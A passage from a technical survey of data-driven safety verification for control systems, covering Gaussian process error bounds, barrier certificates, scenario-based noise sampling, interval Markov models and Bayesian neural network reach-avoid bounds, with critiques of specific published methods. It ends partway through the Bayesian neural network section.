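The kernel's function space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different states, together with certain limits of such sums. For f = Σ αᵢ κ(·, xᵢ), the squared norm is Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ). A single copy of height 1 has norm 1. Subtracting one copy from another centred 0.5 away gives a function that rises only to 0.12 between the two centres but has norm 0.48. Functions that change quickly relative to their height have a large norm for that height.

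For the kernel above, a norm of at most B implies that |f(x)| never exceeds B and that B is a Lipschitz constant. It also bounds every higher derivative. In the example, a Lipschitz constant of 2 alone would allow f to reach 1.25 between the recorded states 0 and 1, even with perfect measurements, whereas the norm bound of 2 keeps f below 0.77. Assuming these bounds on the higher derivatives reduces the amount of data needed.

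### From errors to bounds on safety

Jackson and colleagues divide the safe set into cells. For each cell they compute the range of predictions μ(x) over the whole cell and the largest σ(x) in it, which gives a worst-case error ε for a chosen δ. With n coordinates, each needing its own regression, there are three cases for a target cell:

- If every prediction lies inside the target and more than ε from its edge, the transition probability is at least (1 − δ)ⁿ.
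- If every prediction lies outside the target and more than ε from it, the probability is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.
- Otherwise the interval is [0, 1].

With two coordinates and δ = 0.05, the first two limits are 0.9025 and 0.0975. The 2020 version uses one ε for all cells. The later versions choose ε separately for each pair, setting it to the distance between the range of predictions and the edge of the target, and then compute the δ that this distance allows. A target far from the predictions gets an upper limit close to zero. The robust recursion on intervals then gives a lower and an upper bound from every cell.

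The meaning of these bounds is less clear than the papers suggest. A deterministic system is either safe or unsafe from a given initial state, so its safety probability is 1 or 0. A bound of 0.95 can only express confidence in the data, and Fiedler and colleagues (2021) stress that the probability in the error bound refers to the measurement noise. The recursion nevertheless counts it as a new risk at every step. Over ten steps, the limit of 0.9025 falls to 0.36, although the error bounds hold for all states and all steps together with confidence of at least 0.90.

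Fixing δ once and keeping it outside the recursion would be cleaner. This would give a set of initial states from which the system is safe, with a stated confidence. The approach also works for systems with random transitions. Suppose x' = f(x) + v, where v is normal noise with a known standard deviation of 0.1, and the error bound shows that f(x) is at most 0.7. The next state is then below 1 with probability at least 0.9986, and the confidence in the error bound is kept separate from this probability.

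### Case studies

All the test systems are simulated. In the 2020 paper, the safe set is a square of side 8, and in the 2025 nonlinear test, the domain is a square of side 4. The measurement noise is about 0.01.

| System | Data points | Cells | Outcome | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three linear systems, safety over 10 steps (2020) | 1,000 | 1,024 | Lower bound of 1 in much of the set, 0 where the motion leads out | Not reported |
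| Linear system, unlimited horizon (2022) | 200 | 1,600 | Finer cells bring the lower and upper bounds closer together | 8 minutes |
| Nonlinear system, reach a goal and avoid an obstacle (2025) | 2,000 | 16,384 | Many starts certified at 0.95, with a wide undecided band | 38 minutes |
| Vehicle with three coordinates under a fixed controller (2025) | 100,000 | 309,092 | 49.3% of the volume certified at 0.95, 26.4% shown to fail, the rest undecided | 35 hours |

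In the tests with several actions, the bounds hold for every way of choosing actions. For example, Jackson and colleagues combined two of the linear systems and let the controller switch between them at each step. They found starting cells from which the system stays in the safe set for 1,000 steps no matter how the controller switches. The vehicle test is closest to verifying a fixed policy, because in that test the regression learns the closed loop directly.

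More data narrows the transition intervals, but with diminishing returns. On another linear system, Skovbekk and colleagues compared their average width with the width they would have if f were known. The learned intervals were 48 times wider with 100 measurements, 24 times with 500 and 16 times with 2,000, while the run time rose from 2.9 to 140 seconds.

Bounding the predictions and σ over each cell takes most of the time. The nonlinear test took 91.2 hours in the 2022 preprint, and the published version cut this to 38 minutes with a different software package. The regression also becomes slow with large data sets, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of points. For the vehicle, Skovbekk and colleagues therefore used only the 1,000 nearest measurements for each region. Each region then has its own error bound, so δ must be divided among the regions for the overall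 confidence to be sound. This increases β only slightly, because β depends on δ only through the logarithm of 1/δ.

### Where the norm bound comes from

The three records in the example can't establish that B = 2 is large enough. The least complex function through them has norm 0.76, but a new calculation shows that another function, with norm about 5.2, also passes exactly through all three and takes the state 0.5 just outside the safe set. As with a Lipschitz constant, data can show that a proposed B is too small but never that it is large enough.

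Skovbekk and colleagues recognise that guessed constants would invalidate the guarantee, and propose a formula instead:

B = (largest value of |f|) / √(smallest value of κ).

They bound the largest value of |f| with a Lipschitz constant and one known point, but the formula that turns this value into a bound on the norm is wrong. A counterexample is the difference of two of the earlier bumps, centred at 0.25 and −0.25, on the interval between those centres. Its largest value is 0.118 and the smallest kernel value is 0.882, so the formula gives 0.125, but the true norm is 0.48. The proof compares two matrices entry by entry, but the property it needs concerns the matrices as a whole. No formula based only on the largest value of |f| could work for this kernel, because functions with the same largest value have ever larger norms as they oscillate faster.

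The formula can also give a uselessly high value on a large domain. On a square of side 4 with a length scale of 1, it gives about 3,000 times the largest value of |f|. If λ is set as the theorem requires, 2,000 measurements cannot bring σ below 0.022, so the error bound would be at least 66 times the largest value of |f|. The published results are far more informative, so the calculations presumably used smaller constants than the text implies.

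The choice of kernel is also a problem, because the obvious guess from the three records, f(x) = x/2, has no finite norm under the squared-exponential kernel. Every function in the kernel's space tends to zero far from the origin, and its values on any small interval determine it everywhere. No function in the space can therefore equal x/2 even on [−1, 1], because it would then equal x/2 everywhere and grow without bound. The same argument excludes every system in the case studies, linear or nonlinear.

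As the papers note, functions in the space can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, so the certified regions may well be right. But the theorem requires f itself to be in the space. Engineers could avoid this problem by subtracting a known linear part before the regression or by adding a linear term to the kernel.

A closed loop that includes a neural network may need a different kernel, because many networks compute functions with kinks and this space contains no such functions. If the network picks from a short list of actions, engineers can avoid the problem by learning the dynamics separately for each action, as they would with sampled transitions.

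### Guessed constants in practice

Fiedler and colleagues found in 2021 that control researchers commonly replaced β with an ad hoc constant because the theoretical bounds were too conservative to use. With such a constant, the guarantees no longer hold. The tighter formula for β removes much of the reason for using one, but it still requires B. The 2021 paper suggests that B might be obtained from domain knowledge and leaves a systematic method to future work.

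In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues studied this problem in SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trying only settings that a Gaussian process predicts to be safe. SafeOpt learns a measure of performance rather than the dynamics, but it relies on the same error bound. To the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used heuristics instead of a valid bound, and so had lost its safety guarantee. They call the assumed norm bound "a central obstacle to real-world usage".

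*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers cannot currently derive a norm bound B from the prior knowledge they typically have. It also cites earlier numerical experiments in which an invalid bound led to significant safety violations. This objection is stronger than the one against Lipschitz constants, because an engineer can often work out how fast a pendulum's speed responds to its angle, but B does not correspond to any comparable physical quantity.

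### Working without a known norm

Fiedler and colleagues propose Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO). Its safety test uses a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement noise. The Gaussian process only helps choose which setting to try next, so a bad kernel can waste trials but cannot make an unsafe setting pass the safety test. SafeOpt already requires a Lipschitz constant, so LoSBO assumes less about the unknown function, though it needs a hard limit on the noise. In their experiments, LoSBO also performed better than existing methods on several classes of functions.

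For verifying dynamics, the same step would remove the advantage of needing less data. With a Lipschitz constant of 2 instead of a norm bound of 2, the three records are no longer enough to certify the system.

Other papers try to estimate the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) does not require a tight bound in advance, because a bound that is too high makes the algorithm overcautious and one that is too low may make it unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. It criticizes LoSBO for relying on a noise limit and a Lipschitz constant, which are also unknown, and argues that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm. But the function of norm 5.2 shows that data alone cannot bound the norm, so any such proof must assume that the unknown function resembles some class of functions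 for which the estimate works.

One can also drop the bound B and assume that the dynamics are drawn from the Gaussian process, which then serves as a prior. Jackson and colleagues note that their intervals also work with error bounds derived from such a prior. The guarantee then holds relative to the prior.

### Learned kernels

The error bound applies to a kernel chosen before anyone sees the data. In 2020, Jackson and colleagues tuned the kernel's parameters on the same 1,000 points they used for the regression. A year later, Fiedler and colleagues pointed out that bounds of this type do not directly cover that practice, but they also proved that moderate errors in the kernel weaken the bound only gradually. The 2025 version fixes the length scale at 1.

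Deep kernels involve much more tuning, because they pass the state through a trained neural network and apply an ordinary kernel to the network's output. They are useful for systems with many coordinates because the network can learn which combinations of coordinates matter, so the regression may need fewer measurements. Training the network on one batch of data and running the regression on another keeps the kernel fixed in the sense the theorem requires.

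But the norm bound becomes even harder to justify, because it now refers to a function space produced by training. Suppose the network gives the states 0.2 and 0.6 the same output. Every function in the space then assigns them the same successor. If their true successors differ, f lies outside the space and no value of B is large enough. The standard deviation σ does not reflect this error, since many measurements at 0.2 would make σ small at 0.6 as well.

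## Known equations with an unknown noise distribution

Gaussian process regression learns a system's dynamics from data, but sometimes the dynamics are already known from physics. Engineers may know a drone's mass, thrust and drag well enough to write down its equations of motion, so that only the distribution of the wind is unknown. The system is then x' = f(x, v), where f is known and includes the fixed policy. The data are M independent samples of the noise v, drawn from the same distribution as the noise in deployment.

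Knowing the equations removes the need to extrapolate between states. If engineers record a gust while the drone is in one place, they can put the same gust into f at any other state and calculate where it would have sent the drone. One noise sample is therefore informative about every state, unlike a recorded transition of a black-box system, which is informative only about the state where it began. If the system can jump out of the safe set from a narrow gap between the samples, the jump will appear in the equation. Engineers only have to learn how often each kind of gust occurs.

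If the noise is added to the state, engineers can recover it from any recorded transition by subtracting the predicted next state from the measured one. Any error in the equations then ends up in the recovered noise. Suppose the true system is x' = 1.1x + v, but the engineers believe it is x' = x + v. At x = 0 they recover the noise correctly, but at x = 0.9 every recovered value is 0.09 too high. If they recorded all their transitions near 0, they would see no sign of the outward drift, and their safety bounds could be far too high. A simple check is to compare the noise recovered in different parts of the state space.

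### Barrier functions

A barrier function B assigns every state a number that works like a danger score. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 at every unsafe state. The safety bound uses two quantities:

- η is the largest value of B over the initial states.
- β is the largest expected increase of B in one step, meaning the largest value of E[B(x')] − B(x) over all safe states x, or zero if that value is negative.

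From every initial state, the safety probability over H steps is then at least

1 − (η + βH).

The bound goes back to a 1967 book by Harold Kushner. Laurenti and Lahijanian derive it from the backward recursion, in which V(k, x) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state between step k and the horizon. The derivation shows that V(k, x) is never more than B(x) + (H − k)β:

1. At the horizon, V is 1 at unsafe states and 0 at safe ones, so it is at most B.
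2. Suppose the claim holds at step k + 1. For a safe state x, V(k, x) is the average of V(k + 1, x') over the next states, which is at most E[B(x')] + (H − k − 1)β.
3. By the definition of β, E[B(x')] is at most B(x) + β. Substituting this gives B(x) + (H − k)β, so the claim also holds at step k.
4. For an unsafe state, V is 1 and B is at least 1, so the claim holds there as well.

At step 0 this gives a failure probability of at most η + βH. The method needs no cells and no step-by-step calculation of V. The difficulty is finding a function for which η and β are both small.

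### Why the bound stays below the true value

For the random walk x' = x + v on [−1, 1], B(x) = x² is a valid barrier, because it reaches 1 exactly at the edges. The noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so E[(x + v)²] − x² = 0.01 at every state, and β = 0.01. The walk starts in [−0.25, 0.25], so η = 0.0625. Over ten steps the safety probability is at least

1 − (0.0625 + 10 × 0.01) = 0.8375,

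compared with a true value of 0.9884.

Laurenti and Lahijanian searched for barriers by computer. Polynomials of degree 4 gave 0.8275, degrees 12 and 16 both gave 0.8386, and a neural network gave 0.802. For degree 2 they report only 0.001. The polynomial x² gives 0.8375, which is higher than their results for degrees 2 and 4, so the search evidently did not find the best polynomial in either case.

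But better optimization would not close the gap. The barrier x² loses accuracy because it counts safe states as partly unsafe. A walk that ends at 0.5 has not failed, but it contributes 0.25 to the average of x². For walks that start at 0.25, this average grows to 0.1625 after ten steps, and nearly all of that comes from walks that are still safe.

An alternative is the indicator function, which is 0 at safe states and 1 at unsafe ones. Then η = 0, but a walk at the edge leaves with probability 0.5 on the next step, so β = 0.5. Over ten steps βH = 5, and the bound on the safety probability is zero. The formula adds the risk at the edge for every step, even when the walk is near the centre and has almost no chance of leaving.

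A good barrier compromises between these two. A barrier that is 0 within 0.12 of the centre and then rises as a parabola to 1 at the edges gives 0.849. A rough new calculation suggests that no barrier with a single constant β can give more than about 0.87. Letting B change from step to step would remove this limit, since V is a time-varying barrier with no expected increase, but finding V means solving the original recursion. The gap between the bound and the true value also widens with time. At twenty steps, the barrier x² gives 0.7375, while the true value is between 0.92 and 0.93.

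The expected increase of x² depends on the noise only through its mean and mean square. The same bound of 0.8375 therefore holds for any noise distribution with mean 0 and mean square at most 0.01.

### A certificate that withstands the sampled noise

The main study of barriers under unknown noise is the one that Wu and colleagues presented at the 2026 conference on Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control (HSCC). Their strongest result uses a different kind of barrier, which they call robust. It is a function h that is at most 0 outside the safe set and satisfies

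h(f(x, v)) ≥ γ h(x)

for every safe state x and every possible noise value v, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Let S be the set of safe states where h is positive. If the system is in S, then h is still positive after one step, so the system is still in S. If the inequality held for every noise value, the system would never leave.

Such a function often does not exist, because a rare enough gust can push almost any system out of the safe set. Wu and colleagues therefore require the inequality only for the M sampled noise values, though still for every safe state. They choose the coefficients of h that maximize its average over the safe set. The constant function h = 0 always satisfies the constraints, but it leaves S empty, so the procedure gives no certificate.

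The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced in 2006, bounds how often new noise will violate the inequality. It applies to convex optimization problems, in which the average of any two permitted solutions is also permitted. In a convex problem with m unknowns, at most m of the sampled constraints determine the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged.

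Now add one new noise value to the M samples. It can violate the existing solution only if it would be one of the values that determine the solution to the enlarged problem. Before anyone looks at the data, each of the M + 1 values is equally likely to be among them, so the probability of a violation is at most m/(M + 1). Like the coverage of a conformal radius, this figure is an average over data sets. For a guarantee with a separate confidence level, Wu and colleagues use the condition

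M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m),

which guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that a new noise value breaks the inequality with probability at most ε.

For example, a polynomial of degree 4 in two coordinates has m = 15 coefficients. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 200 × (13.8 + 15), or about 5,800 samples. Each new noise value then satisfies the inequality at every safe state with probability at least 0.99, and the system stays in S as long as every value does. Over k = 10 independent steps, the safety probability is therefore at least (1 − ε)^k = 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, for all starting states in S at once.

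Raising the confidence requires few extra samples because δ appears only inside a logarithm, but lowering the risk requires many more. To certify a safety probability of 0.99 over ten steps instead of 0.90, the engineers would need ε of about 0.001 and roughly 57,000 samples.

The engineers could also use the 5,800 samples as the noise for about 580 simulated runs of ten steps each, all from the same starting state. If every run stayed safe, the exact binomial bound would certify a safety probability of 0.976 from that state at the same confidence. The robust certificate gives a lower probability but covers every starting state in S.

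This method also works when gusts persist from one step to the next, although Wu and colleagues assume independent noise. If each deployed noise value has the sampled distribution, the chance that any of ten values is bad is at most 10 × 0.01, even if the values depend on one another, so the bound drops only from 0.904 to 0.90. The original samples still have to be independent, so engineers should record them far enough apart. The earlier bound 1 − (η + βH) can fail when gusts persist, because a gust that has pushed the walk towards an edge is likely to push it further on the next step.

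The certificate requires the dynamics to pull the system back from the edge. It certifies nothing for the random walk. Any positive noise sample moves the rightmost states of S out of S, so the only solution is an empty S. For x' = x/2 + v, however, the function h(x) = 1 − x² with γ = 0.75 satisfies the inequality for every noise value up to four standard deviations, and S covers nearly the whole safe set. The certified 0.90 is still very pessimistic, because the true probability of leaving within ten steps is below one in a million.

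### Ten test systems

Wu and colleagues tested their methods on ten simulated systems with polynomial equations, using a confidence of 99.9%. For the robust certificate, their baseline knows the exact range of the noise and finds a set that the system never leaves under any noise in that range. The table shows the share of the safe set that each method certified in five of the tests:

| System | Coordinates | Permitted risk per step (ε) | Noise range known | Noise sampled |
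|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear test system | 2 | 0.01 | 45% | 65% |
| Predator–prey model | 2 | 0.1 | None | 73% |
| Jet engine | 2 | Up to 0.99 | None | None |
| Nonlinear test system | 3 | 0.1 | 79% | 86% |
| Lorenz model | 6 | 0.1 | None | 97% |

The sampled method found a certificate for seven of the ten systems, and the baseline found one for three. However, the baseline guarantees safety forever, while the sampled certificate in the first row guarantees safety with probability 0.951 over five steps. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee falls to 0.35 after ten steps. In the last two rows of the table, each step lasts 0.01 units of time, so the system moves very little in ten steps.

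The sampled method is also slower, because each sample adds a constraint. For the first system, reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.01 raised the computing time from 3.5 to 463 seconds. Using more coefficients enlarged the certified set for the predator–prey model but shrank it for the first system.

The jet engine's noise is spread uniformly over a wide range, so even a few samples include strong disturbances, and no certificate holds for all of them. For such systems, Wu and colleagues use an ordinary barrier B and replace its expected value after one step with the average over the samples plus a margin τ. Averaging balances rare strong disturbances against common weak ones.

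They compare the result with a baseline that knows the noise distribution exactly. For the jet engine, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe for one step, averaged over the safe set, was 0.518 with sampled noise and 0.528 with known noise. The difference equals the margin τ = 0.01, and it is almost exactly τ in their other tests too, so the closeness of the two results mainly reflects the margin they chose. A small margin requires many samples. For the first test system, the stated formula requires at least 21 million at τ = 0.01.

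All these calculations use software that proves a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The theorem requires only that f be continuous, but a neural policy generally makes the closed loop non-polynomial, so verifying such a policy would need other software.

The value of m for the published program may also be too low. As printed, the program adds the same auxiliary polynomial to the constraints for every sample. If the software does the same, its coefficients are additional unknowns, and the formula requires more samples. Giving each sample its own auxiliary polynomial would avoid this.

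### One state at a time or all states at once

The ten-step bound works because a good noise value satisfies the inequality at every safe state. Wu and colleagues call this a state-uniform guarantee. They also prove a weaker, state-pointwise version using the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns a family of functions can produce. This version bounds the risk of the next step, with confidence 1 − δ, for any one state chosen beforehand. With ε = 0.01, δ = 10⁻⁶ and 15 coefficients, it needs about 70,000 samples, twelve times as many as the scenario approach, but it does not require the optimization problem to be convex.

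With a pointwise guarantee, the data sets that give a false bound may differ from state to state. With δ = 0.05, every possible data set could give false bounds on 5% of the safe set. The engineers might correctly certify the first step and then find the system in that 5%, where the bound on the next step is false, so they cannot multiply the one-step bounds. A uniform guarantee allows the multiplication because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds hold for all states simultaneously.

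Wu and colleagues leave multi-step results for pointwise guarantees to future work, but a new calculation gives one if the policy was fixed before the noise was sampled. The states visited in deployment then do not depend on the samples, so at each step the chance of visiting a state for which the data lead to a wrong conclusion is at most δ, averaged over data sets. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the chance over ten steps averages at most 10⁻⁵, so it exceeds 0.01 for at most one data set in a thousand. With 99.9% confidence, the safety probability from a given start is at least 1 − 10 × 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.89. This bound is close to the uniform result, but it needs twelve times as many samples and applies to only one start at a time.

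The barrier that uses a sample average has the same limitation, and Wu and colleagues claim only one-step safety for it. As in their 2025 paper, they suggest reapplying it at each step, but this gives no bound for a whole run.

They also criticise three papers from 2022 and 2024 by Ali Salamati, Majid Zamani and co-authors, which find barriers from data using Chebyshev's inequality. This inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true expected value, provided that the function being averaged doesn't depend on the samples. But the optimizer uses those samples to choose the barrier. In an extreme case, it could pick a function that is 0 at every sampled successor and 1 almost everywhere else, so that the sample average would be 0 and the true expected value 1.

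Wu and colleagues say that the step "requires additional justification" but do not claim that any published certificate is false. A restricted family of barriers, such as polynomials with bounded coefficients, can't fit the samples as freely as in the extreme case. A valid proof would have to use that restriction, for example by bounding the error for every barrier in the family at once.

### Barriers for unknown equations

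The criticised papers address a harder problem because they do not assume known equations. Without the equations, a verifier can check the barrier's expected increase only at sampled states, and it needs Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the barrier to bound the increase at the states in between.

Engineers who know the equations don't have to add a margin to β for the states they haven't sampled. Suppose instead that they know only that the random walk's dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The barrier is again x², capped at 1 outside the safe set, and has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Between two states a distance r apart, E[B(x')] and B(x) can each differ by at most 2r, so the expected increase can differ by at most 4r. If every state is within 0.005 of a sampled one, the engineers have to add 0.02 to β. Over ten steps, this lowers the bound from 0.8375 to 0.6375, before any allowance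 for sampling error.

Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control*, avoids Lipschitz constants by assuming that the equations are polynomials with unknown coefficients, and that the engineers can list all the terms that might appear in them. The engineers must also supply upper bounds on the mean and covariance of the noise, which they can estimate by repeating an experiment from the same starting state with the same inputs. Lavaei, who co-wrote one of the criticised papers, notes that scenario methods may need millions of independent trajectories in practice, which makes them better suited to simulators.

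The data are several noisy recordings of the same experiment, and successive states within a recording may depend on one another. The method uses the average of these recordings to search for a barrier and a controller together. In one of Lavaei's three case studies, no controller could guarantee safety against every disturbance in a bounded range, but the method found a controller with a probabilistic guarantee.

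The list of terms replaces the Lipschitz constant as the critical assumption. Unnecessary terms are harmless in principle, but the guarantee does not apply if the list omits a term that appears in the true equations, such as a sine. Engineers can often derive the form of the equations from mechanics or circuit theory even when they cannot measure the coefficients.

### Unlimited horizons

The bound (1 − ε)^k shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows, but the probability of staying safe forever can still be positive. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) assume that the engineers know the range of the noise, and that the noise can come arbitrarily close to any value in it. They show that the probability is then positive from some starting state if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant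 set, which is a set the system cannot leave under any noise in the range.

For example, if the noise lies between −0.3 and 0.3, the system x' = x/2 + v can never leave [−1, 1], because the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 from the centre. The random walk with the same noise has no invariant set in [−1, 1], so it eventually leaves wherever it starts.

Finding an invariant set requires only the equations and the range of the noise. The samples are used to bound the probability that the system reaches this set within a finite number of steps without first becoming unsafe. Once the system is in the set, it has no further risk of becoming unsafe. The guarantee depends heavily on the assumed range, since a single disturbance outside it could push the system out of the set.

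### Interval models from noise samples

*Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) also uses noise samples to estimate the transition probabilities of an interval Markov decision process. It covers linear systems with added noise of any distribution. Its aim is to design a controller that reaches a goal while avoiding unsafe states, and the way it designs the controller simplifies the statistics.

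The method divides the state space into cells and gives each action a target point, usually the centre of a cell. The controller calculates the input that would take the system exactly to the target if there were no noise. The model permits an action in a cell only if the controller can do this from every state in the cell. The next state is then the target plus the noise, wherever in the cell the system started, so the transition probabilities are the same throughout the cell. The method therefore does not need to widen the sampled successors or assume a Lipschitz constant.

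Suppose x' = x + a + w, where w is the noise and the action a can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. From every state x in [−0.5, 0.5], the action a = −x would make the next state 0 if there were no noise. The engineers add each of the N recorded noise values to this target of 0 and count how many results fall in each cell. They can reuse the same N values for every other target. For a target of 0.1, for example, they add 0.1 to each value and count again.

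Badings and colleagues turn each count into an interval and test this on a case where the noise is uniform on [−4, 4], the target point is 0 and the cell is [−1, 1]. The true probability of landing in the cell is therefore 0.25. They vary the number of samples from 25 to 12,800 and repeat each experiment 100,000 times. Their lower limits are better than those from Hoeffding's inequality, but their upper limits are worse.

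With 200 hits in 800 samples and an allowed error of 0.001, their formula gives an interval from 0.18 to 0.33. The formula is the exact binomial bound with the allowed error divided by an additional factor of N, which comes from deriving it through the scenario approach. That factor is unnecessary here because the engineers fix the cells in advance and each sample is either a hit or a miss. Without it, the same data give an interval from 0.20 to 0.30.

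Like DARSY, the method divides the total allowed error among its intervals. A grid of 40 × 40 cells with one target per cell has about 2.6 million pairs of target and destination. On a regular grid, only the destination's position relative to the target matters, so Badings and colleagues divide the error among only 7,841 intervals.

The confidence does not fall as the horizon grows, because intervals that are correct stay correct at every step, and the method can handle unlimited horizons. The safety bound can still loosen with time. If the upper limit on the probability of leaving the safe set is 0.001 too high, the worst-case calculation repeats that excess at each step, and the bound loosens by about 0.01 over ten steps.

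The model assigns probability zero to any cell that no sample reached, so the guarantee's stated confidence does not cover rare events. This apparently applies to the car experiment of Nazeri and colleagues.

Some systems have fewer inputs than state coordinates. For example, a drone described by position and velocity, with acceleration as its only input, cannot reach an arbitrary target in one step. Badings and colleagues merge two steps into one, which gives the controller two inputs to choose. The model then includes only every second state, so the analysis could miss a brief excursion into an unsafe region between them.

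A trained policy will rarely steer every state in a cell to the same point. The engineers can still use the noise samples, because the known equations let them calculate, for each sample, a region that contains every successor of the cell under that policy. They can then count these regions the same way DARSY counts its widened successors. For a neural policy, they need software that bounds the network's output over each cell, but they do not have to guess how fast the dynamics can change.

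## Bayesian neural networks and guarantees relative to a posterior

Error bounds for Gaussian process regression require a limit on the complexity of the dynamics, which engineers can rarely justify. They can instead start from a prior over possible dynamics and update it with the recorded data to get a posterior. In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues used a posterior over neural networks to bound the probability that a given policy controls a system safely. They extended the method in *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (2024).

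### A distribution over networks

An ordinary neural network that predicts the next state has one fixed list of weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over such lists, and each list w defines a model f^w of the dynamics. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each list by its likelihood, which is the probability density of the recorded transitions under that model, and rescales the results to total 1. Networks that predicted the data badly lose probability. Those that remain probable tend to agree where data are plentiful and may differ widely elsewhere.

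Wicker and colleagues assume x' = f^w(x, a) + v, where v is normal noise with a fixed variance. Averaging over the posterior gives a transition kernel:

T(A | x, a) = ∫ Prob( f^w(x, a) + v lies in A ) p(w | data) dw.

This is the kernel they verify, in place of the real system's unknown one.

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior of a realistic network, so researchers use two approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws a sample of networks whose distribution approaches the true posterior as the sample grows. Variational inference fits a normal distribution over the weights, which is faster but tends to understate the uncertainty.

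### From weight boxes to a bound

The papers bound the probability that the system completes a reach-avoid task within the horizon, regardless of what happens after it reaches the goal. Bounding the safety probability instead would require starting the calculation with the value 1 in every safe cell at the horizon, not only in the goal cells.

The method divides the state space into cells and works backward from the horizon. For each cell at each step, the software does the following:

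1. It draws a network from the posterior and puts a box around its weights, so that each weight can vary by a small margin.
2. It computes the range of actions that the policy might take in the cell.
3. It passes the cell, the actions and the weight box through the network together. The result is a box that contains every possible next state, which it widens to allow for noise.
4. It finds the lowest bound, already computed for the following step, among the cells that this box touches.
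5. It repeats this for many boxes that do not overlap, multiplies the posterior probability of each by its lowest bound, and adds up the products.

Weights outside all the boxes count as failures. The third step comes from *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020), which tracks the smallest and largest value that each unit of the network can take. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that linear bounds on each layer are usually tighter but take more computation.

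The following example uses invented numbers and a "network" with a single weight, x' = wx + v, which already includes the policy. The cell runs from 0.4 to 0.5, and the noise stays within ±0.1 with probability 0.99. One box contains the weights from 1.0 to 1.2 and has posterior probability 0.7. The next state then lies between 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. A second box, from 1.2 to 1.4, has probability 0.2 and leads to states between 0.38 and 0.8. Suppose that the cells from 0.3 to 0.7 already have a bound of 0.9, and the cell from 0.7 to 0.8 has only 0.5. The new bound is

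0.99 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72.

This becomes the cell's value when the software moves back another step. The published algorithm is cruder because it sets one threshold per cell and counts boxes below it as zero. With a threshold of 0.9, the second box would add nothing and the bound would be 0.62.

Choosing the box size is difficult for real networks. A network with six inputs, 50 hidden units and four outputs has 554 weights, including the constant terms. If the posterior is an independent normal distribution for each weight, a box that extends three standard deviations either side of each weight's mean contains only 22% of the probability. At four standard deviations it contains 97%, but a wider box also produces a wider range of next states. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, developed better ways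 to search for safe weights, but for single predictions rather than whole trajectories.

### Redrawing the weights at every step

The recursion adds up the posterior probability afresh at each step, which, as Wicker and colleagues (2024) state, amounts to drawing a new network every time the system moves. Redrawing keeps the model Markov. With one fixed network, earlier moves would reveal something about the weights, so the next state would depend on the whole history.

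But a real machine usually has one fixed set of dynamics. If its motor is weaker than expected at step 1, it is still weak at step 10. Redrawing the dynamics at each step would suit a machine whose dynamics changed at random, but the posterior describes the engineers' uncertainty, not random changes in the machine.

Redrawing the model from the posterior at each step can underestimate the safety probability. Suppose the posterior gives probability 0.9 to a model that never fails and 0.1 to one that fails immediately. Drawing one model and keeping it for all ten steps gives an average safety probability of 0.9, whereas redrawing the model at each step gives 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

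The computed safety probability can also be much too high. Suppose a system starts at 0 and moves 0.11 in the same direction at every step, and the engineers consider both directions equally likely. The safe set is [−1, 1]. The system leaves it at step 10 either way, so its safety probability over ten steps is 0. If the model redraws the direction at each step, it leaves only when all ten draws agree, so its safety probability is 0.998. A sound bound for the redrawn model may therefore be unsound for a fixed system, even if the posterior is perfect.

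Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen had already pointed out in *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models* that PILCO, an earlier reinforcement learning method, ignored the correlation of model errors between steps and so underestimated the uncertainty of later states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) compares redrawing the network at every step with keeping one network for each simulated trajectory. Keeping one network matches the assumption that the true dynamics do not change, and it separates randomness in the system from uncertainty about its dynamics.

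With fixed weights, each network has its own safety probability, so the posterior over weights gives a distribution over safety probabilities. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the expected return of a policy in this way. For safety, the result would be a statement such as "with posterior probability 0.95, the safety probability is at least 0.9". This has the same form as a PAC guarantee, but the outer probability is over possible systems, given the data, rather than over possible data sets. Extending the weight boxes to fixed networks would be harder, because a box would have to lead to safe states from every cell that the system might visit.

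### Certified bounds and simulated runs

The main experiments of 2024 simulate a puck that moves in a plane, with two coordinates for position and two for velocity. The policy has to steer it around obstacles to a goal. The dynamics model has one layer of 50 hidden units, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo supplies the posterior. Certification over 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores. Wicker and colleagues compare a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning with one that they chose to maximize the bound:

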